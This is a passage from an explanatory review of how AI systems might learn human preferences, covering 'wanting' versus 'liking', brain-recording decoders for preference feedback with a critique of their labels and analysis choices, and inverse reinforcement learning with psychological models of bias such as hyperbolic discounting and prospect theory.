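Sotala wanted a definition of preference that did more than rank options. In one task for small children, the child gets the treats on whichever tray she does not point at. Three-year-olds understand the rule but often point at the fuller tray anyway, so their choices alone would suggest that they prefer fewer treats. A ranking also doesn't show how to apply people's preferences when the world changes. American law traditionally gave landowners control of all the air above their land. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court agreed. Anyone who knows why people care about owning land can see that owners lost little by this, but the old rule alone doesn't show it.

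A learner built on Sotala's definition would first map what a person finds rewarding, then map her concepts and the feeling attached to each, and use the result to predict how she would rank outcomes. For the woman in the canteen, it would need to know how she feels about "fruit" and "cake", and about "being healthy" and "breaking a resolution", both when she is hungry and when she is full. The map might show her conflict clearly without resolving it. Sotala admits that his framework does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order wishes, and that the brain may contain several reward-learning systems.

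A related proposal identifies values with valence, the goodness or badness of an experience, and explains valence as prediction error. It treats the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each a little like a thermostat, that keep what they sense close to what they predict. In this theory, an experience feels good when the error is small and bad when it is large. Evolution has fixed some of the predictions, such as having enough to eat, so the brain acts to make them come true instead of revising them. If the theory were right, researchers could measure values in neurons and would have much less to infer from behaviour.

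The theory does not specify which predictions a person has. The woman's morning order would reduce the error in a prediction such as "I eat well", and her evening choice would reduce the error in "I have cake when there is some". Any behaviour reduces some error if the person is assumed to have suitable predictions. The theory therefore constrains the interpretation of her preferences as little as the greedy planner does, which treats whatever a person does as what she wants. Researchers would have to measure her fixed predictions separately from her choices. They would also need to know what a feeling is about, since a bad feeling at the counter might concern the cake, the queue or a promise she has made to herself.

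### "Wanting" without "liking"

Measuring how good something seems to a person is harder if the brain handles wanting it and liking it separately. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues assumed that wanting a reward and liking it always went together. Most researchers thought the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure. But *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* (2015) summarizes evidence that destroying up to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions did not reduce rats' "liking" reactions to sweet tastes. The dopamine theory of pleasure also fitted addiction badly. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) points out that if drugs made the dopamine system more sensitive and dopamine were pleasure, addicts should enjoy their drugs more and might need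 less of them.

Berridge uses "wanting", in quotation marks, for the pull of a reward or of anything associated with it, and "liking" for the pleasure of getting it. Evidence that "wanting" can occur without "liking" comes from rats that pursue something painful. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) put an electrified rod in a chamber and switched on a laser whenever a rat came within two centimetres of it. The laser activated neurons in the central amygdala that the researchers had made sensitive to light. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept away. The stimulated rats flinched at each shock as the controls did, but they kept coming back. A nearly identical rod without current did not attract them.

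In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the experiment and found that stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a session, compared with fewer than two for controls. The stimulated rats also repeatedly climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. When the laser stayed off for a day, they touched the rod only two or three times, and when it came back on, the attraction returned. About 40% of the stimulated rats would not work to receive the laser on its own but were still strongly drawn to the rod, which suggests that the attraction did not depend on the laser being pleasant. Nguyen and Berridge caution that the rats may have "wanted" the rod and not the shocks.

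Warlow and colleagues also found raised activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex of rats drawn to the rod. This does not prove that those neurons represented the rod as highly valuable, but it suggests that a device that used activity in this area to measure what is good for an animal could make a serious mistake.

The woman in the canteen could have a much milder version of this split. The sight of cake might pull her strongly even if she would enjoy the fruit just as much. She may also have a conscious desire with a goal she could state, such as eating better. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* (2023) distinguishes this everyday sense of wanting from "wanting" in quotation marks. An assistant could therefore measure the pull of the cake, the pleasure of eating it and the strength of her stated goal, and get three different answers about what she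 prefers.

Hayden and Niv limit their argument to "wanting". Sotala chooses "liking", because a craving that brings no pleasure seems to him closer to a compulsion than to a value, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. On his view, someone who takes cake over fruit should be measured while she is eating, since a recording made as she reaches for the plate may mostly capture wanting. If she enjoys the fruit as much as the cake, it becomes more plausible that she gave in to temptation. If she enjoys the cake more, she may still sincerely want to give it up. Choosing among these signals requires a normative assumption.

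### A preference as a description of a person

In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong argues that "this person has these preferences" is an interpretation someone adopts for a purpose, not a fact about the world. It feels like a fact because people instinctively interpret one another in much the same way. Armstrong imagines an AI that has read all of social science and can predict people perfectly, and argues that it would not be wrong to conclude that they are fully rational.

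A milder view is that preferences are real patterns at a higher level of description than neurons. A traffic jam can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards, and examining a car's engine would not reveal the jam. Similarly, "she could have had the fruit" describes a person and makes no sense as a description of a synapse. Someone who holds this view can accept that the brain uses a single good-or-bad signal for most decisions and still deny that the signal is what people mean by values. An AI would then need to learn preferences at the level at which people talk about them.

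The two views differ on whether there is a right answer about what a person prefers. If preferences are patterns, an AI that calls everyone fully rational has missed a real pattern, whereas for Armstrong it has only adopted an interpretation that doesn't suit people's purposes. The rat experiments don't show which view is right. Any careful observer could find the physical difference between "wanting" and "liking", however they interpreted the rats, but calling one of them the rat's preference requires interpretation.

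Measurement is still useful on Armstrong's view, but designers would first settle what the assistant is for and what they are willing to assume, and then measure whatever those assumptions refer to. They should measure how the woman feels the next morning if the aim is to spare her regret, or her pleasure while she eats if the aim is to give her enjoyable meals. Someone looking for a higher-level pattern would probably learn more from months of choices and remarks than from one very precise recording at the counter.

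### Values that people learn from each other

Another, openly speculative account places values in the brain but traces most of them to language and culture. On this account, people learn which ideas go together from what they hear and read, much as they learn the rest of a language. The brain's reward system then attaches good or bad feelings to some of those ideas. Hunger and pain take over when they are urgent. But someone who has enough to eat gets few such strong signals, so she often relies on ideas about what one should do, which come mostly from her culture. Feelings also spread between ideas that often appear together. If everyone around her mentions fruit along with self-discipline, fruit may come to seem better to her even if she eats no more of it.

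On this view, when she fills in the canteen form, she decides in words, hours ahead, which brings up ideas such as "healthy". At the counter she can see and smell the cake, and older habits of reward have more influence. To study her values, a researcher would look at how she talks about food and which ideas she connects with cake, perhaps guilt or birthdays. If brain recordings were useful at all, the areas that process language might be a better place to start than the orbitofrontal cortex.

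The account does not establish that the morning order deserves more weight. She may have picked up her ideas about fruit from diet advertising that she would reject if she thought about it. She has also learned from her culture that people who work hard deserve a treat.

### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* challenges the assumption that an AI should try to satisfy preferences. A preference is only an ordering of two options and contains no reasons. "She prefers fruit" could mean that she tends to choose it, enjoys it more, or judges it better all things considered. A learner given only the ordering will struggle to predict what she would endorse when offered something new.

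The paper proposes that people construct preferences from their values in three stages. They evaluate each option using several concepts, such as health and pleasure, then weigh these evaluations against each other as far as they can, and then decide. The weighing depends on context and sometimes fails. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she would risk poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom might neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them, and giving each country a single score would hide this.

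The proposal is compatible with the work of Hayden and Niv, which the paper cites. People need not go through every stage each time they choose, because habits can store the results of earlier choices. An observer can still interpret those habits in terms of the person's values.

On this account, the woman may care about health and pleasure all day but weigh them differently in the morning and in the evening. She may have no overall preference between fruit and cake for a scanner to find, and perfect recordings of both moments would show two different weighings. It would be more useful to learn what she means by "healthy", whether sharing a dessert with colleagues matters to her, and how she explains the trade-off when asked.

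The paper instead proposes aligning an AI system with standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A personal assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant, which might order the fruit as she asked, remind her of it in the evening, and leave the cake where it is unless she had requested otherwise.

Such an assistant would still need to infer a lot about her. The paper notes that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. But the assistant could act without a final ranking of fruit and cake, and where the evidence left her goals unclear, it could ask her or let her choose.

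## Learning preferences from brain recordings

Researchers have tried to learn preferences from brain recordings partly because asking people what they want doesn't always work. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013) point out in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* that people answering hypothetical questions tend to overstate what they would pay and to favour options that seem virtuous. The woman in the canteen could sincerely tell an assistant that she wants fruit and then take the cake. Others, such as people with advanced ALS, a disease that destroys control of the muscles, can hardly answer at all.

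### From a recording to a reward

Most of these experiments follow the same steps. A person looks at something, such as a picture of a snack or a robot at work, while a device records her brain activity. Researchers cut the recording into short windows and reduce each one to a list of features, such as the average signal and how steeply it rises. They label each window, for example as "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". Then they fit a decoder, a statistical model that predicts the label from the features, and test it on windows that were not used to fit it.

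An AI system can use the decoder's output as a reward. If the decoder estimates an 80% chance that the person has just noticed a mistake, the system gets a low reward for what it just did. The system can also use the output as a trigger to revise its answer whenever the person seems dissatisfied.

What a decoder can pick up depends on the recording device. Donoso (2026) compares the main devices in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, and *Beyond Self-Report*, a review of consumer research methods, gives figures for fMRI.

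| Device | What it measures | Speed | Precision and reach | Practical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Electrical activity, through electrodes on the scalp | Fast, often hundreds of readings a second | Coarse, mostly the cortex (the brain's outer layer) | Cheap and portable, but movement disturbs it |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen, by shining near-infrared light through the skull | Slow, because the blood response lags by 5 to 7 seconds | Moderate, only the surface of the cortex | Portable and fairly tolerant of movement |
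| fMRI | Blood oxygen, in a magnetic scanner | Slow, about 2 to 5 seconds | A few millimetres, across the whole brain | Expensive, and the person has to lie still |

EEG could separate the woman's first reaction to the cake from her second thoughts, but it couldn't show precisely where in the brain either occurred. The fNIRS signal is delayed, so by the time her response to the cake appears, she may already be looking at the queue. Of the three, only fMRI can measure activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards. But she would have to be inside a scanner, so fMRI couldn't record her while she queues for dinner.

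### Predicting choices from people who are only looking

The older experiments tested whether brain activity can predict a choice before the person knows there will be one. In *Choice from non-choice* (2011), Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues scanned people who were looking at items without choosing between them. Activity in two areas picked in advance, the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, predicted which of those items people later chose outside the scanner. The researchers concluded that these areas represent value in a similar way whether or not a choice is required.

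Smith and colleagues ran a larger test of the idea. Their participants looked at pictures of 100 snacks during an fMRI scan. Afterwards, without warning, they were asked to choose between the snacks in 50 pairs, and they received one of the snacks they chose. For each person, the researchers fitted a model to 48 pairs and used it to predict the other two, then repeated this with different pairs left out. For just over half the participants, the models did significantly better than guessing and were right 68.2% of the time. For the others, the models were not clearly better than guessing, so the expected accuracy for a person picked at random is lower than 68.2%.

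The researchers cared more about whether the models' probabilities were reliable. A model that gives a snack a 70% chance should be right about seven times in ten. When the predicted probability rose by ten percentage points, the actual frequency rose by about eight, so the models were slightly overconfident. A value learner has to weigh a brain reading against other evidence, and it can use a reliable probability directly in that calculation, unlike a prediction of "cake" with no probability attached.

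Smith and colleagues did not test whether the scans added anything to what participants could have said about the snacks. They thought the scans probably did, because automatic processes that people are not aware of influence their choices. Participants also chose right after the scan, when they were about as hungry as they had been during it. A scan of the woman at nine in the morning might predict what she orders then but not what she takes at six.

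Accuracy can be lower when the options are more alike. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) used fMRI to predict choices between food packages with at most 61.2% accuracy. One of the two brain areas that best predicted choices processes vision. A decoder that relies on such an area may be responding to how the package looks, which could correlate with the choice without being a preference.

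### Decoding how well an agent plays

More recently, researchers have tried to turn brain recordings into feedback for AI systems. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) fitted 25 people aged 19 to 27 with an fNIRS headband. The participants watched or controlled a simulated robot arm that had to place a cube, a spacecraft that had to land between flags, and the bird in the game Flappy Bird.

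When people were watching, the agent played well until a random moment, when the software made it play badly for the rest of the attempt. The researchers labelled everything before that moment "optimal" and everything after it "suboptimal" or "worst-case", depending on how bad the play was. For a finer score, they measured how far each action was, on average, from what ten well-trained agents would have done. When people were playing, the researchers labelled their actions in the same way.

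None of these labels depended on what the participant thought. Someone who enjoyed watching the spacecraft crash would still have produced recordings labelled "worst-case". When a participant controlled the spacecraft, a bad label meant she was playing badly, so the decoder might have learned to detect effort or confusion.

The paper measures success with the F1 score, which combines two questions: how many of the windows flagged as bad really were bad, and how many of the bad windows the decoder flagged. If P and R are those two proportions, then

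F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A decoder scores 0.58 if 70% of the windows it flags are bad but it flags only half of all the bad windows. Decoders trained on a group of people and tested on other windows from the same group averaged 0.67 with two classes and 0.46 with three, where guessing would give 0.50 and 0.33. Decoders trained and tested on a single person scored 0.79 with two classes and 0.75 with three.

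The decoder did much worse on people it had never seen. Averaged over the six combinations of task and role, its two-class score was about 0.49, no better than guessing, and its three-class score was about 0.29, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers then gave the decoder a fifth of the new person's data to adjust to, which raised the two-class score to only about 0.55 and the three-class score to about 0.41. They report gains of 17% and 41%, but these are relative to very low starting scores.

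The good scores within a group or a single person may also be inflated. Each window lasted five to seven seconds, but windows started only a second or two apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If one went into the training set and its neighbour into the test set, a decoder could do well just by recognising that they came from the same moment. The paper reports the proportions of the split but not how the researchers handled the overlap.

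### "Satisfied" or "unsatisfied"

A decoder for preferences should probably learn from people's own judgements. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to this. Ten healthy participants each completed 130 trials while wearing a cap with 64 electrodes. In each trial they read a prompt, looked at an image that an AI had generated from it, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". They then rated the same image again, and the researchers discarded the trial if the two ratings differed.

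The best decoder, which other researchers had already trained on large collections of EEG recordings, matched the button presses 80.68% of the time. A much simpler method reached 77.85%. The decoder used two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press, to keep out signals from moving the finger. Two results suggest that this worked, since accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before the press, and leaving out the electrodes over the brain's movement areas made the least difference. Leaving out the frontal electrodes lowered accuracy the most, but only to 75.88%.

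So the decoder was probably detecting a judgement and not a movement, but it is less clear what the judgement was about. GPT-4o had written the image prompts, not the participants, and many were tests of accuracy, such as a prompt for seven ice cubes and three coins. "Unsatisfied" could simply mean that the picture had the wrong number of ice cubes. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that activity at the back of the head reflects a comparison between the image and the text.

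Discarding inconsistent ratings makes sense for training, because a label that changes within seconds is hard to learn from. But it means the 81% applies to images people were sure about. An experiment that treated the canteen woman's morning and evening choices as repeated ratings would exclude her.

Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder to improve AI-generated images. If the decoder's probability of "satisfied" for an image was below one half, a second AI model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt for another try. The share of images that participants found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92% with GPT-4o as the image generator, and from 3% to 28% with Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model.

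The decoder only determined whether the process continued. The second model identified what was wrong with the image and how to fix it without using the EEG. The paper compares the final images with the first attempts, but not with images from a system that revises just as often and ignores the EEG. Such a system might have produced as much improvement, so the result does not show how much the recordings helped.

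Suppose 65 out of 100 first images are satisfactory and a decoder is 80% accurate for both good and bad images. It accepts 52 of the good ones and sends 13 back for a revision they didn't need. It also accepts 7 of the 35 bad ones. About 12% of the accepted images are then bad, compared with 35% if the system accepted everything. This is an improvement for someone who cannot press a button, but a button would work better for anyone able to use one.

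### Robots that learn from brain signals

Another kind of feedback comes from error-related potentials, brief changes in the EEG that occur when someone notices an error. They are involuntary, so a person can give this feedback just by watching. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used them to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. A decoder estimated the probability p that the observer had noticed an error, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p in addition to its ordinary rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

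By the end of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signal and in none with the ordinary rewards alone. It succeeded in 54% with a detailed reward that the researchers had written by hand, based on how closely the arm followed an ideal path. The results varied widely from run to run, but the brain signal seems to have provided much of the benefit of the handwritten reward.

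However, the EEG came from an older experiment in which 12 people watched a real robot, not this simulated arm, and the labels recorded whether that robot had made an error. The researchers replayed the recordings while the simulated arm trained. The recordings can carry information about the arm's movements only if "error" recordings are replayed when the arm errs, which requires the simulation to already have a definition of an error. The paper says that the recordings were aligned in time with the simulation, but does not explain how the researchers matched them to the arm's behaviour.

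The decoders' results were more encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a thesis on the same experiment, reports that accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, even though each decoder was trained only on the eleven people it wasn't tested on. Error-related potentials may therefore carry over between people better than the fNIRS signals did.

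How much weight to give the brain signal is a separate problem. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the formula

total reward = ordinary reward + α × (0.5 − p),

so that a likely error costs the arm something and a likely correct action earns it something. Without the brain signal, the arm succeeded 22% of the time. With α = 0.3 it succeeded 37% of the time, but with α = 0.5 only 14%. At the higher weight it had fewer collisions and became too cautious to finish the task. In Kim's thesis, which used the earlier reward formula and shorter training, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. Someone who wants to choose α well needs another way to tell whether the robot is doing what people want, and that is what the brain signal was supposed to provide.

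Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, reused fNIRS recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered the simulated robot arm. They fed the decoder's output into the learning process at different points. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference. Using it to decide which past attempts the robot should study more often helped a little. It worked best when used to adjust the robot's estimates of the future reward from each action. The signal helped only if it came early in training.

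To check that the brain signal was responsible for the improvement, the researchers randomly flipped some of the decoder's outputs. The benefit shrank as they flipped more, and they concluded that the improvement came from the neural signal. But the software controlled whether the robot acted well or badly in the watched attempts, so it already had the correct labels, and the decoder's output was an imperfect copy of them. If the researchers had copied the labels directly from the software and added random errors, the copy would also have become less useful as the errors increased. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from feedback this unreliable, but it does not show that the brain added information. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may not reflect the participant's true judgement.

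### Can a decoder know more than its labels?

These experiments differ in what their decoders learned to predict.

| Study | Where the labels came from | What a perfect decoder would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Choices between snacks soon after the scan | Which snack the person takes |
| Santaniello and colleagues | The quality of the agent's play | How well the agent is playing |
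| Zhang and colleagues | Two button presses that agree | Which button the person presses when she is sure |
| Kim and colleagues | Whether a robot made an error in an older experiment | Whether the observed robot made an error |

None of the labels in the table is a preference in the sense a value learner needs, and this leads to an argument that decoding preferences is circular:

1. Training adjusts a decoder until its output matches the labels as closely as possible.
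2. The labels come from outside the recording, for example from choices, ratings or a rule about good performance.
3. If the labels are systematically wrong about what a person wants, a decoder that repeats the mistake therefore scores well, and one that avoids it scores badly.
4. The recording cannot show that the labels are wrong, because nothing in it is marked as a preference.
5. So a decoder cannot settle what a person wants if the labels leave it open.

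Suppose the canteen offers a different cake every day, and each day at noon researchers record the woman's brain while she looks at pictures of the fruit and the cake. One team trains a decoder on the recordings labeled with what she ordered that morning, and another uses the same recordings labeled with what she takes that evening. Both decoders might be right 80% of the time by their own labels, but the two sets of labels differ on the days when she changes her mind. Choosing between the decoders requires a normative assumption about whether her morning or evening choice counts, and more accurate decoding would not remove it.

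The third premise applies only to systematic mistakes. If the woman accidentally presses the wrong button one time in ten, and these slips are unrelated to her earlier brain activity, a decoder with enough data can learn the underlying pattern and become more accurate than her button presses. But if she presses "satisfied" whenever a friendly colleague has baked the cake, the decoder will learn to repeat that mistake.

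A stronger reply is that a decoder is useful because it can make predictions in cases without labels. Smith and colleagues want to predict choices in situations where nobody has observed any, such as how much people would give up to protect a coastline. They had repeatedly heard the objection that nobody could ever check such predictions, and they answer that economists make predictions of this kind all the time. They argue that if the link between brain activity and choice holds across many different situations, including some that resemble the new one, it is reasonable to rely on it there. They accept that this requires an assumption that cannot be tested directly, but think a reasonable case can be made for it.

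This reply seems right about prediction. A decoder trained on a few hundred of the woman's meals could estimate how she would react to a dish she has never tried, and no list of past choices contains that information. This depends on a stable link between brain activity and preferences, and the evidence for one is mixed. The people Zhang and colleagues most want to help cannot press the buttons that produced the training labels, so their decoders would have to be trained on other people's brain recordings. The fNIRS decoders failed at this, while the decoders for error-related potentials mostly succeeded.

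But the reply does not address the argument about what the labels mean. A decoder trained on evening choices will predict evening choices about new dishes. If the choices it was trained on are lapses, it will predict new lapses, perhaps very accurately.

### How much depends on the analysis

Even with agreed labels, researchers have to make many decisions to get from the raw recording to a result, including how to filter out noise, how to correct for head movement, which features to keep and what counts as a significant effect.

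*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) measured how much these decisions matter. Seventy research teams received the same fMRI recordings of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Every team tested the same nine hypotheses about how particular brain areas respond to possible gains and losses. Several concerned the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which many neuroscientists think holds a common scale of value.

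No two teams analysed the data in the same way. They largely agreed on four of the nine hypotheses, with 84% reporting a significant effect for one and only about 6% for each of the other three. They disagreed more on the remaining five, for which between 21% and 37% reported an effect. The teams' maps of brain activity before the significance cut-off were more alike than their conclusions, and combining the maps showed considerable agreement, so some of the disagreement came from turning a graded result into a yes or no.

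Decoding studies are partly protected against this because they test their decoders on held-out data, but a researcher who tries many versions and reports the best one can still end up with an inflated score. In the fNIRS work, results differ widely between two papers from the same group. The earlier one, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), describes the same three tasks and also had 25 participants aged 19 to 27, so the recordings are probably the same. It reports 72.2% for three classes, while the later paper reports 46%. One likely reason is that the later paper discarded surplus examples to make the classes equally common, a step the earlier paper left for future work. In the earlier paper, keeping only some of the features also raised the score of one type of decoder from 72% to 86.3%.

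An assistant that relied on such a decoder would also be relying on all these decisions. If two reasonable analyses lead to opposite conclusions about whether the woman is pleased with the cake, the assistant has learned little about her. A good precaution is to choose the method in advance and then test it on new recordings, preferably from new people.

### Learning what the brain itself is rewarded for

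Some researchers would like to infer the objectives that the brain itself learns from, including its reward functions, rather than only read off one reaction at a time. An AI could then be trained on something closer to the source of human preferences than a collection of ratings. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault et al., 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, discusses this approach.

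One method is to guess an objective, train a neural network on it, and compare the network's activity with recordings from a brain doing the same task. If a network trained for one objective resembles the brain more closely than networks trained for others, that objective becomes a better candidate. Researchers have used this approach mainly for vision and other senses. It is attractive for value learning because nobody has to label individual moments as "satisfied", which avoids the most direct form of the circularity.

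The comparison may not identify one objective, because networks trained for different purposes can develop similar activity. Even if it did, we would still not know which reward an assistant should serve if, for example, the woman's brain had a strong built-in reward for sugar and a weaker one for approval from others.

Donoso proposes training large AI models directly on brain data. He observes that all voluntary actions originate in brain activity. If A is everything a person observably does and B is everything her brain does, then B determines A and contains much more. A scanner captures only an approximation of B, which he calls B*. He hypothesizes that B* includes useful information about human thinking that never shows up in A, and that models trained only on text and ratings therefore miss it.

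For preferences, he suggests "reinforcement learning from human brain", by analogy with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one version, fMRI would record several brain areas involved in valuation at once while people evaluate something. Besides reward and value, the recordings could carry signs of confidence, novelty, effort and self-control. Since such recordings are scarce and expensive, he would save them for the training steps where they are most useful. The paper reports no experiment that tests the proposal.

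A richer signal could be more useful than a thumbs-up. If the woman chose cake with low confidence and little sign of self-control, an assistant would have more information than the choice alone. But the argument depends heavily on the step from B to B*. A complete record of the brain would contain everything that produces her choices, whereas the scans by Smith and colleagues predicted choices between snacks only 68% of the time, and only for about half the participants.

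Donoso also argues that some of these signals are automatic and therefore more objective than ratings. An automatic signal is harder to fake, but it can still reflect craving. He accepts that inferring a mental process from activity in a brain area is not straightforward, since the same area can be active for different reasons. Researchers identify value signals by how well they match people's choices, so using one as a reward relies on those choices as labels, even if another laboratory collected them years earlier.

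Recordings do have one advantage that may grow with time. Donoso points out that later discoveries could reveal new signals in existing scans. If neuroscientists learned to tell a lapse from a considered choice, they could reinterpret old recordings of the woman at the counter, whereas a stored button press would still show only that she chose cake.

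## Learning preferences through a model of human psychology

A decoder for the canteen woman's preferences depends on someone's view of which of her choices to trust, and that view is only implicit in the training labels. A descriptive psychological model, which describes how people actually decide, feel and err, makes the view explicit. A learner with such a model can treat her choice of cake in the evening as the result of both what she wants and how she errs, and try to estimate both from the same choices.

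### Estimating wants and biases together

The simplest kind of inverse reinforcement learning fixes the whole planner in advance and leaves only the reward function to find. A psychological model fixes only the planner's form. A designer might decide that people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, but leave open how impatient this particular woman is. If θ (theta) stands for all such unknown quantities, Bayes' rule applies to the reward function and θ together:

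P(R, θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, θ) × P(R, θ).

The learner updates its beliefs as it would for rewards alone, except that each candidate is now a combination of wants and weaknesses. An assistant that only needs to know what she wants can add up the results over θ:

P(R | behaviour) = Σ P(R, θ | behaviour), summed over all values of θ.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any preference fits any behaviour, but their proof relies on planners few psychologists would propose, such as one that ignores its reward function. A designer who allows only planners of a chosen form rules these out by assumption, so behaviour can be evidence for or against a preference.

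Economists have a parallel tradition called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields independently developed closely related mathematics, including the Boltzmann formula for choice probabilities. But economists explain the randomness with random utility. They assume the person always takes her best option, for reasons that the observer can't fully see, such as how her stomach feels today. On that reading, an unexpected slice of cake isn't a mistake, so an assistant might leave her alone when it would have corrected her if it had used the same formula to model mistakes.

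### What goes into the model

People sometimes act on false beliefs. If someone walks across town to a café that closed last week, a learner that assumes she knew it had closed may conclude that she enjoys the walk.

Hyperbolic discounting means that the value of a reward falls steeply over the first stretch of waiting and more gently after that. In the version that Evans and colleagues use, a reward at delay d is multiplied by

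1 / (1 + kd),

where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days like $3.23, so the person would rather wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day arrives she changes her mind and takes the $100. A constant rate of discounting, which takes off the same percentage every day, never produces such a reversal.

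Prospect theory is a model of choice under risk that psychologists built from experiments. As *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) summarises it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further pound matters less the further they are from that point. The theory also includes loss aversion, which means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, and probability weighting, which means that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the value of a gain or loss x is

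v(x) = x^a for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for losses,

with a between 0 and 1 and λ (lambda) above 1. Take a = 1 and λ = 2. A coin toss that wins £15 or loses £10 is worth £2.50 on average, but it feels like a loss of £2.50, so the person declines. A learner that left out loss aversion might decide that she didn't care about money. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) built a modified version of this curve into inverse reinforcement learning, partly because its few parameters are easy to interpret.

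Loss aversion could matter in the canteen too. If the woman already thinks of the fruit she ordered as hers, swapping it means losing it, and the cake has to attract her about twice as strongly as the fruit before she swaps. Her switch would then be evidence that the cake attracts her more strongly than it first appears.

Planning depth is how many steps ahead someone works out before relying on a rough guess. A chess player who looks three moves ahead may lose her queen on the fourth even though she wanted to keep it.

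Resource-rational choice means choosing in the way that gives the best result after the time and effort of thinking are counted against it. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes how the theory includes this penalty in the person's own utility function. This is more ambitious than listing biases one at a time, because the aim is to derive many of them from limits on time, memory and attention. For example, taking whatever is at the front of the counter may be sensible for someone who has been making decisions all day.

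### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues combined false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in one of the first full examples of this method. The example is set on a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is especially tempting when it is nearby.

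Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café. They could have much the same preferences and the same impatience, and differ only in how well they predict their own choices. Economists call Alice naive, because she plans as if she will value doughnuts at the shop door the way she does when she sets off. Beth is sophisticated, because she predicts that she would give in and so avoids the shop.

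The learner doesn't know a walker's rewards, beliefs, impatience or level of random error, or whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of this bias. From Alice's walk alone, it concludes that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she headed for it, but not much more, or she would have walked past the doughnut shop.

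If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have been heading there without knowing that, and then settled for the café. The learner keeps this explanation of her route alongside temptation. A strong liking for noodles becomes plausible only if she also wrongly believed the shop was open.

In the most interesting case, the same person takes three walks, ending up twice at a doughnut shop and once at the café, which she reaches by Beth's detour. A learner whose model leaves out time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, and a higher one if the designer assumes that very noisy behaviour is rare. The detour is evidence that she prefers the café because it is hard to explain unless she was avoiding something.

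The researchers checked whether such inferences are reasonable by asking people to make them. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw the walker go to the café twice, then rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In the second, 71 people who knew nothing about the walker beforehand wrote their own explanations. They now favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation, and the model also ranked these explanations higher. The three kinds of explanation people gave most often were also the three that the model ranked highest.

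In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's probability of 0.59. The match is weaker than it looks, because the reported margin of error of seven percentage points includes an even split, and because the share of people who give an answer is not the same quantity as one observer's confidence in it. The result is still evidence against the idea that people simply assume someone prefers the option they chose most often, since that would have produced a clear majority for doughnuts.

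Using human judgement as the standard can show that the learner reasons like a human observer, but not that either of them is right about the walker. In this case the walker was a drawing on a map, so it had no real preferences to check against. The researchers listed finding another standard as a priority.

### Newer models of the planner

Later work has mostly replaced or extended the planner. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people as planners who search a little, act, and then search again. This lets a learner infer a person's goal even when their plan backtracks or fails irreversibly, which is very hard to explain with a model that assumes nearly optimal action.

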